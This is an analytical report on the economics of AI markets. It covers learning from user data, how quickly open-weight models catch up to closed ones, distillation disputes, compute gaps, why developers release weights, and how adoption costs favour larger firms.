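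In their model, two firms sell to the same customers in every period, and a firm's product gains value with each period of sales until it reaches a maximum. The firms compete on price, and each will sell at a loss today if the extra learning will earn enough later.

A made-up example shows when a newcomer can win. Customers value the leader's agent at $16 a year, and the leader has nothing more to learn. They value the newcomer's untrained agent at $10, but it will be worth $18 once it has learned from use. Both cost the same to run, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The leader can cut its price as far as its cost, so the newcomer has to sell at $6 below cost while it is learning. After that its agent is $2 better, so it earns $2 a year from each customer. The result depends on how many years the learning takes:

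| Years of learning needed | Losses while learning | Value today of later profits | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $12.00 |
| 2 | $11.40 | $16.20 | $4.80 |
| 3 | $16.26 | $14.58 | −$1.68 |

The newcomer enters if it can learn in one or two years but not if it needs three, even though its agent would eventually be better than the leader's in every case. The leader's data keeps out only newcomers that learn slowly or have little to gain from learning. A newcomer that starts from a good open-weight model has a smaller gap to close, so it loses less money early on.

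Hagiu and Wright find that the conditions for winning are the same for both kinds of learning, but that the winner earns more when learning is across users. With within-user learning, customers know that leaving a firm gets costlier the longer they stay, so they demand a better price at the start. Within-user learning also gives a firm no advantage with new customers. A firm is in the strongest position when it combines the two. Customers then want to be with the firm they expect others to choose, because its product will improve fastest and switching later will be costly.

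Agents could easily combine learning shared by all users with learning specific to one customer. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, built on the weights that all users share. But a customer can also keep the learning for itself. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that users run on their own machines and that improve as they work. In that case the model's maker gains no hold over the customer.

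The model leaves out fixed costs and assumes that everyone knows in advance how fast each firm will learn. In 2024, nobody knew how much coding agents would improve. Investors may refuse to fund years of losses when the reward is uncertain, which would help established firms more than the table shows.

### Distribution as a source of capability

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that because of RL, access to users now helps developers make their models more capable. When most progress came from pre-training, a developer could improve its model without knowing what people did with it. Now progress depends more on practice in realistic tasks, and firms whose agents people use at work, such as Anthropic with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex, are best placed to see those tasks. A developer that only releases its model's weights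 does not see how people use them. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate, possibly by training directly on users' feedback.

In a later essay, he predicts an oligopoly of closed laboratories at the top, with Anthropic and OpenAI earning high margins from customers who always want the best agent (Interconnects, 2026). He thinks open models will do cheaper, more repetitive work and create more value in total, spread over many companies. He was also surprised that the leaders had not already pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power they have.

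Composer suggests changing Lambert's argument to say that the advantage belongs to whoever runs the product, even if another company trained the base model. Cursor had the users and Moonshot did not, so Cursor could improve an open-weight model in ways Moonshot could not observe. If many application firms did the same, capability would spread among them, even though each kept its improvements private.

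How much a firm learns from its users also depends on the quality of their feedback. Few people rate an agent's work, so developers look at clicks, copied text and skipped answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with these signals. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but a user who does nothing may have been satisfied or given up. Some kinds of answer also attract more reactions than others, regardless of quality.

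The noise still contains useful information, however. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a preference-prediction model's accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent. Few customers would let a supplier film their eyes at work, so a commercial product would probably gain less.

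Real use also provides only one attempt per task. A customer who asks an agent to book a hotel will not score 64 different bookings, so there is no group of attempts to compare. Tan and colleagues found that learning from a single attempt can leave better behaviour undiscovered. To address this, they save a copy of the task, let the agent try again in isolation, and have the model score the extra attempts, using the customer's one verdict as a guide. This works only to the extent that the model can judge its own work.

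Many customers do not let suppliers learn from them. OpenAI and Anthropic have by default left business customers' data out of training, and Cursor offers a privacy mode. Businesses pay the most and set the most realistic work, so the leading laboratories can't use much of their best experience. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also notes that the computers where a developer trains its model usually have no access to the places where customers use it. The advantage Lambert describes is therefore smaller than the number of users implies, and it favours firms with many individual users who have agreed to share their data.

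Some firms sell the data they collect from users. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese model developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of work. At those prices, 10,000 records of user actions cost 10 to 30 million yuan, which a laboratory without popular products of its own could pay. A contact at the developer DeepSeek advised one founder, whose application already made a profit, to stop making products and sell the data.

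Developers can also replace the user with a model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) trained an agent by RL to work out what software somebody wants, with a simulated user answering its questions. A laboratory with no customers can train agents this way as often as it likes. Jackson and colleagues object that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so an agent trained this way will learn some habits that suit only the simulation. Concentration will depend heavily on how much simulated users improve, because good ones would let any laboratory produce experience that only some firms have now.

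The evidence so far comes mostly from programming, where tests can easily grade an agent's work and engineers respond to an edit within an hour. Shopping agents could also learn from use. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains agents both on what shoppers do and on the instructions they give during a conversation. In legal advice and medicine, the outcome may be known only years later, and a satisfied client may have received bad advice, so learning from use should give the leaders less of an advantage.

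### Agents on the road

Software agents can practise cheaply because a developer can copy a task and run 64 attempts at once. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, by contrast has to put cars on the road. It began as a Google project in 2009 and did not reach 100 million driverless miles until July 2025.

A system learns little from many of those miles, because most driving is routine. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* uses driverless cars as its main example of a product in which rare cases matter. A moderate amount of driving may be enough for a system to handle 90 per cent of situations, but getting from 99 to 99.99 per cent takes far more. Customers get most of the value from that last step, since a car that fails in one dust storm out of ten is not safe to release. Extra data therefore remain useful long after they would have stopped mattering for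 film recommendations.

Showing that a driverless car is safe also takes many miles. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. Driverless cars with the same death rate would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 240 million miles without a death (e⁻³). A company would therefore need about that many miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are safer than human drivers. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 2.4 years to cover that distance, and the company may have to start the count again after a major change to the software.

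Simulation helps, and Waymo uses it heavily, but Jackson and colleagues note that robotics is much harder to simulate faithfully than programming. A realistic traffic simulator also needs recordings of real traffic, so the company with the largest fleet has the best material for building one. A newcomer in programming can buy good practice tasks from a vendor, but no equivalent vendor supplies the rarest and most dangerous driving situations. One car's experience can improve every other car in the fleet, which is the more profitable kind of learning in Hagiu and Wright's model.

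The leader's position is still uncertain. Tesla collects driving data from cars its customers have bought, so it does not have to pay for a whole fleet, although a human is driving for most of those miles. A better method could also make driving data less valuable. Speech-recognition programs such as Nuance's Dragon used to improve by learning each user's voice, which made it harder to switch. Then, as Hagiu and Wright describe, researchers used existing collections of speech to train systems that could understand almost anyone from the start, and many companies began to sell them.

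## How fast a lead is copied

Nuance lost its lead in speech recognition when a better method became available to everyone. A developer of AI models can also lose its lead to copying, and the speed of copying limits how much it can earn. The *lag* is the time it takes for a capability of the best closed model to appear in a rival or open-weight one. By most estimates for 2026, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind, and much of that range comes from differences in how studies define catching up.

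### How a capability spreads

Some copying needs only public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Rivals can also learn from a product whose maker publishes little, because its release proves that such a product is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

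Developers have become more secretive in response. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods now spread mainly through employees who change companies. This also helps the leaders, because they can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

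Using released weights is the quickest way to copy a lead because the recipient doesn't have to train anything. A company can run the model as it is or train it further, as Cursor did with Kimi. Distillation is slower because the follower still has to train its own model, but that model can learn from a closed model's outputs.

The last route is falling cost. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell partly because chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and partly because the computing power that algorithms needed halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

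### More followers and a moving leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling cost. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first.

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training, a follower spends $10 million, and the cost of training a model of a given capability falls 3.6-fold a year. After about 22 months the follower can afford the leader's original model. But by then the leader's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the old capability has spread and the leader is still ahead. This calculation assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. In practice the leader probably gains ground, because the largest developers have raised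 their spending fastest and keep many of their methods secret.

The value of a lead depends on the job. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is of little use. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and smaller firms catch up once the leader reaches it. Many office tasks may be close to such a ceiling. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

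In stock trading or a lawsuit, a small advantage over the opponent can decide the result, so customers will keep paying for the best model.

### Measuring the lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each score a closed model reached, it measured how long an open-weight model took to match it. The lag averaged 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI counted a statistical tie as a match, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counts as having matched GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

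The lag varied widely within that period. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of training, then the others work out what it did and catch up. An average over several cycles is therefore a poor guide to how far behind a follower will be just after the next jump.

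For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher rather than tie. Counting ties makes the lag look shorter, and noisier scores produce more ties. The difference in scores gives an estimate that doesn't depend on a rule about ties. The best closed model led by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was equal to about seven months of progress.

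Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and did not count ties. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. If that takes 100 days, the average lag over those 100 days will be 114 days, almost twice the lag at release. Comparisons made on release day therefore understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

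Government testers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer exercises in simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the longer ones. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

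### Why scores may understate the lag

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, and the questions may also end up in its training data. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

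The private figure could also be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform slightly worse. Some of the private questions have also been exposed to closed laboratories. These problems probably don't explain the whole difference, but they are reason to treat ten months as the top of the range.

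Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much a single test can mislead. In August 2026 it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight models*).

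| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, ties count | 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| The same index, ties count | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same index, ties do not count | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
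| Raschka's comparison, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka's comparison, best American one | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

All of these figures compare models that the public can use. The leading laboratories also have unreleased models, and Axios reports that some American laboratories have slowed releases because of security risks. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival matches it in August, the measured lag is four months, but the laboratory had the capability seven months before its rival. The four-month lag is the right one for profit, since a model without customers earns nothing directly. The seven-month lag matters for capability and control, because the laboratory could use the model in its own research from January.

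Followers hold models back too. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so its own engineers had the model before anybody could download it.

### Distillation and the dispute over its importance

In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model (the teacher) many tasks and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. This lets the developer skip some of the experiments that made the teacher good. Distillation is an ordinary technique that laboratories use to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but it is disputed when a developer uses a competitor's model without permission.

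In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax might have obtained about 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize used to estimate training costs, 4 billion tokens cost $60,000 and 100 billion cost $1.5 million. Both sums are tiny compared with a leading developer's research budget.

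It is harder to establish how much the student gains. Epoch AI compared R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The largest student, which was almost as big as R1, scored 72.6 per cent, and the smallest scored 28.9 per cent. On some mathematics tests, distillation cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more, but on a broader science test the reduction was only several-fold. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially good at the tests people use to measure them. Overall, it guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times as far, which would not make up for having a tenth as much as the leader.

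The venture capital firm Sequoia gives distillation a larger role, though it has invested in American developers that would benefit from stricter enforcement. It accepts that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and strong pre-trained models of their own, but argues that distillation shortens the most expensive stage, from a strong model to one near the frontier. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, thinks distillation helps only a little. He argues that the best agents owe more to their training environments, which a competitor can't see in the answers. The leaders can also keep their best model for selected customers, which leaves followers with a weaker model to distil from.

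Both arguments are plausible, and nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can test them properly, because a proper test requires training the same model with and without a competitor's outputs. If the lag stayed the same after enforcement became much stricter, that would be good evidence for Lambert's argument.

### Staying close with far less computing power

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, and from that its computing power. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to about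 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

A single site does not show how much computing power a Chinese laboratory has, since laboratories can also rent chips abroad, but other evidence also suggests that Chinese laboratories have less than American ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

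We can estimate how large a lag this ought to cause. Assume that both sides double their training budgets every year and that each dollar goes 3.6 times as far, as in the image-classification figures. The leader's effective computing power then grows about sevenfold a year. A follower with a tenth as much needs

log(10) ÷ log(7.1) = 1.17 years

to reach the leader's present level, which is about 14 months. A lag of four months corresponds to only a 1.9-fold difference in effective computing power, so the follower must be using what it has about five times as well as the leader. If the true lag is ten months, as the private benchmarks suggest, the follower needs to be only about twice as efficient. The puzzle is therefore much smaller if the public scores are flattering. The calculation is rough, because algorithms for language models may be improving faster than those for images, which would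 shorten the expected lag.

Distillation could account for much of a twofold to fivefold gain, and skill and timing may account for the rest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* credits Z.ai's long experience since researchers founded the company in 2019. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model, so every improvement came from post-training, according to SemiAnalysis. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the leaders' advantage is shrinking because so much progress now comes after a model ships. A follower doesn't need a new giant training run each time to catch up. But MiniMax and Z.ai still run many experiments of their own, so followers can't simply be copying recipes.

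The lag could also grow. The American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The leaders could use their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects little narrowing over the next two or three years and is much less certain about what happens later.

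### What a lead is worth

A short lead leaves little time to recover the cost of a model. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on one, about what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Once rivals match the model, competition pushes its price down to theirs. The developer therefore has to recover the $5 billion from what customers will pay above the price of the next-best model, after the cost of running it:

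extra income needed per month = cost of the model ÷ months of lead

The last column assumes that 50 million customers share the cost equally.

| Lead | Extra income needed per month | Per customer per month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $1.25 billion | $25.00 |
| 6 months | $833 million | $16.67 |
| 12 months | $417 million | $8.33 |

Tripling the lead cuts the extra income needed by two-thirds, so the difference between the public and private benchmarks matters a lot for profit. However, customers will pay only for an advantage they notice in their own work.

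The calculation leaves out two delays that can change the answer a lot. First, customers don't all leave on the day a rival catches up. If the developer keeps half of its extra income for eight more months, it earns as much from a four-month lead as it would from eight months at the full rate, so it needs only $625 million a month during the lead. Second, new customers take time to arrive. If extra income climbs steadily from zero over the four months, it has to reach $2.5 billion a month by the end.

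The open-weight lag may also be the wrong measure of a lead, because the next-best model is often closed. In spring 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the best models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch AI's general index. The leader was at most weeks ahead of its closest rival. Customers may have preferred one model for reasons the index doesn't capture, but on these scores alone a leader could have charged very little extra.

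Some of the $5 billion also pays for things that outlast the model, such as trained staff, software and knowledge that go into its successor. A developer that releases a new model every few months can charge more for as long as it stays ahead. Whether enough customers will always pay extra to be a few months ahead depends on how many of their tasks have reached a performance ceiling, where a better model would not do them any better.

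### Why developers give weights away

A developer that releases a model's weights lets other companies compete with it to sell that model. Moonshot had a practical reason to release the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after introducing the model in July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks releasing the weights lets Moonshot use other companies' hardware to distribute the model. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers can run it on their own machines, and many will pay a company to host it.

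Other developers have other motives for releasing free models. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run models, and Meta hoped that free models would help its other businesses. Lambert thinks that very few companies have a financial reason as clear as Nvidia's, and that most releases come from principle, generosity or a wish for influence. Influence can be very valuable to a young company with no sales force, since one good release brings users and attention without a marketing campaign.

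Companies' motives for releasing open models can change quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024. By April 2026 Meta was preparing a closed model, though it said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

Funding is the most likely reason for the releases to stop. Staying near the front costs billions of dollars, and a developer that gives away its main product has to find the money elsewhere. Lambert expects this to leave only a few serious open-weight developers, probably before the same happens among closed ones. If the last open-weight developer stopped releasing models, the existing ones would keep working but fall behind. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would double in about seven months.

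Regulation could have the same effect more suddenly. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights while it finished safety work. This only delayed the release, and by October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models may carry a higher risk but suggested testing all powerful models, not just open ones.

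Even a rule that treats all developers alike could burden open ones more. AISI notes that monitoring users, banning them and withdrawing a model all require control over access, which a developer gives up by releasing the weights. A law that required any of these for powerful models would in effect ban their open release. In China, developers also have political support for openness, since President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at a conference in July 2026.

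If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, control would be affected more than prices. Customers could no longer get new models that nobody else can change or switch off. But closed developers would still compete with one another, and Chinese developers could keep selling cheap access to their models without releasing the weights.

### What rivals can copy in each paradigm

In analytics, a competitor can copy the methods in weeks but not the records. Distillation doesn't easily make up for the missing records, because a payments company uses its fraud model inside its own business and shows outsiders only whether a payment went through. The owner's advantage can last for as long as nobody else has equivalent data, and the lag of a few months measured for language models isn't evidence of how long that will be.

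Generative models are the easiest to copy because developers sell the models' outputs, and a competitor can buy those outputs and train its own model on them. The pre-training text is also largely public. But the competitor needs a strong model to start with. In Epoch AI's comparison, the smallest models trained on another model's outputs did much worse than that model.

RL agents fall between the two. Customers see the finished work but not the practice tasks, graders or records of other customers' feedback that taught the agent to do it. AISI's results fit this: GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long exercises that required it to plan and act by itself. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and an agent may stall because it lacks security knowledge rather than planning ability. Lambert expects the lag to grow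 as agents move into fields such as law and healthcare, where the useful material is not on the public web.

GLM-5.3 is evidence that a lead can be copied quickly, because Z.ai greatly improved an agent in two months without a new base model. This would be harder to repeat in fields where a computer can't check the results. Driverless cars are an extreme case. A rival that obtained Waymo's weights would still need cars with similar sensors, detailed maps and enough safe miles to persuade a regulator.

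## The cost of adoption for the firms that use AI

Because rivals copy models quickly, most businesses can choose among several good ones at falling prices. They still have to pay to connect a model to their systems, train staff and change how people do their jobs. Much of this costs about the same however much the business sells, so adoption can favour large firms even when the model is free.

### When adopting pays

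A firm gains from adopting AI if

saving per unit × number of units > fixed cost of adopting

Suppose AI saves a firm $10 on each order after the firm pays its AI supplier, and setting it up costs $50,000 and lasts a year. A firm with 1,000 orders a year would save $10,000 but lose $40,000 overall, so it does not adopt AI. A firm with 100,000 orders would save $1 million and gain $950,000. The break-even point is 5,000 orders a year. The two firms could buy the same model at the same price, so the large firm's advantage comes only from its size.

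The large firm can then cut its price and take customers from the small one. If the small firm loses 200 of its 1,000 orders, adopting AI would save it only $8,000, which puts it further from the threshold.

A better model lowers the threshold by saving more per order, and easier installation lowers it by reducing the fixed cost. At a fixed cost of $5,000, the threshold is 500 orders and the small firm gains $5,000 by adopting. If the $50,000 system lasted five years, the small firm would just break even, but it would lose money if it had to redo the work sooner because its supplier changed the model.

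Adoption costs may also grow with firm size. A large bank has more old software to connect and more staff to train than a small one. If adopting costs $5 for every order, firms of all sizes gain $5 an order.

Many American firms that adopted AI trained staff, developed new ways of working and bought cloud services to accommodate it, according to the site Empirical Economics of AI, which summarizes an earlier Census Bureau study. Firms that did not adopt AI most often said it did not apply to their business, and such firms would save nothing by adopting it, whatever their size. Established routines add to the cost of adoption. Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, told MIT Sloan that very few people redesign their working week from scratch.

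AI use generally rises with firm size. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the results published on 22 October 2026. AI was used by 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5 per cent of those with 100 to 249 and 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, call the pattern J-shaped, because use dips a little after the very smallest firms and then climbs. The smallest firms may use more because a business with two employees has hardly anyone to retrain. Only about one business in ten answered their survey, so the percentages could be off if AI users were more or less willing to reply.

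### Analytics and the growth of larger firms

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied listed American companies from 2010 to 2018, when business AI mostly meant analytics. Companies did not report their AI spending, so the researchers counted AI staff instead. They used 180 million job adverts to calculate how often each skill appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a tool for building neural networks, scored 0.9 and Microsoft Office 0.003. They then searched 535 million career profiles for the highest-scoring skills to work out what share of each company's employees did AI work. The share grew more than sevenfold over the period but reached only 0.29 per cent in 2018.

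Outside the technology sector, companies that added more AI staff grew faster. A one-standard-deviation rise in the AI share of staff, a measure of the typical gap between companies, went with 19.5 per cent more sales and 18.1 per cent more employees over the eight years. Sales began to rise two or three years after the hiring, and these companies had not been growing unusually fast before it, which makes it less likely that successful companies were just hiring more of everyone. Growth was also faster at companies that happened to recruit from universities strong in AI research before 2010, and so found AI graduates easier to hire later.

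The gains depended on company size. Babina and colleagues divided the companies in each sector into thirds by their number of employees in 2010. The same increase in AI staff came with no extra sales in the smallest third, 18 per cent more sales in the middle third and 20 per cent more in the largest. Leaving out the largest 5 per cent of companies changed these results little. Even the smallest third were listed companies, so most businesses in the economy were probably further below the size at which gains appeared.

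Babina and colleagues' main explanation is the data that large companies accumulate as they do business. Money also mattered. Companies with more sales and more cash in 2010 increased their AI staff the most, when such workers were scarce and expensive.

Companies with more AI staff registered more trademarks and product patents, while sales per worker stayed about the same, so the growth did not come from cutting costs. The threshold also applies when AI improves products. If AI makes each unit worth $10 more to customers, a company that sells 100,000 units earns back its $50,000 far more easily than one that sells 1,000.

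Industries that added more AI staff also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index about 120 points higher and a top company's share of sales 1.4 percentage points higher. These estimates are less certain than the ones for individual companies.

### Why concentration may rise and then fall

The link between AI and concentration almost disappeared after 2018. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) repeated the industry comparison using job adverts and added generative AI terms to the list of skills. The share of American job adverts that mention AI skills rose from about 0.5 per cent in 2010 to over 2.5 per cent in 2025. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's share of AI adverts. The markup is the ratio of price to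 the cost of making one more unit.

| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Logarithm of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +0.26 | +0.006 |
| Logarithm of the average markup | +0.05 | +0.04 |

An increase of 0.26 in the logarithm is a rise of about 30 per cent, which would take an index of 2,000 to 2,600. The later increase of 0.006 would take it to 2,013 and is not statistically significant. Its margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 8 per cent, so a link as strong as the earlier one is very unlikely.

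These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and they do not show that AI caused either result. Industries that hired AI specialists early may have been consolidating anyway, for example because their customers were moving online. The second period also includes the pandemic. In addition, a firm can buy a chatbot subscription without advertising for an AI specialist, so job adverts may have become a worse measure of AI use as generative models spread. That would weaken the measured link even if the real one had not changed.

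Firooz and colleagues offer a different explanation, in a paper they label an incomplete draft. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay a fixed cost to use AI. More productive firms are larger, so they adopt first. Cheaper AI then has two effects:

- Firms that already use AI use more of it, lower their costs and take sales from the rest, which raises concentration.
- Some smaller firms find that AI is now worth the fixed cost, adopt it and win sales back, which lowers concentration.

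The first effect is larger while few firms use AI, but the second outweighs it as more adopt. A falling fixed cost produces the same rise and fall in the top firms' share. The share grows at first because the new adopters are among the largest tenth of firms, and adoption becomes worthwhile for smaller firms only later. The pattern holds even when firms can improve AI with their own data, which might be expected to favour the largest firms indefinitely. It also fits Mihet and colleagues' finding that cloud computing favoured data-rich firms while the transformer helped others catch up.

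Concentration peaks in the model when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. The Census Bureau put the share at about 18 per cent at the start of 2026, so Firooz and colleagues conclude that concentration is likely to fall as AI spreads further.

That forecast is uncertain because the model's settings, chosen to match recent American data, put the share of firms using AI at 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the peak. Slightly different settings could place the economy on the rising side. The model also describes an economy that has finished adjusting, so it cannot be used to estimate how many years the fall would take.

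The 15 per cent also depends on how one counts users. By early October 2026 the Census Bureau's figure had reached 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. In the model, a firm counts as a user only if it uses AI in production, a stricter test than paying for a subscription.

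### Why markups need not fall with concentration

In Firooz and colleagues' model, markups can keep rising after concentration has started to fall. Suppose a large firm sells a product for $120 that costs $90 to make, a markup of 33 per cent. Cheaper AI cuts the cost to $80, and the firm lowers its price to $112, which raises the markup to 40 per cent. Large firms in the model can keep part of the saving because their customers are less sensitive to price.

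When AI gets cheaper, this happens at every firm that already uses it, and the average markup keeps rising as the price falls. A lower fixed cost of adoption does little for existing users, who have already paid it, but it brings in smaller firms with lower markups. The average therefore rises at first and then falls along with concentration. Markups rose with AI hiring in both periods, so Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has spread so far more because it got cheaper and better than because it became easier to adopt.

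In the model, society benefits most when AI users receive a subsidy of about 3 per cent of their revenue. This subsidy reduces the largest firms' share of sales but raises the average markup.

An industry with higher markups may pass on only part of its savings to customers even if it is less concentrated, though a higher markup is not necessarily a rent.

### What each kind of AI asks of its users

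Adoption costs differ greatly between the three paradigms. An insurer that wants to predict claims with analytics has to combine records from several old systems, correct missing and duplicated entries, train and test a model, and then connect it to the software that sets its prices. It needs specialists for most of this. Babina and colleagues note that firms that bought the software from a supplier still needed somebody inside the firm to manage the data.

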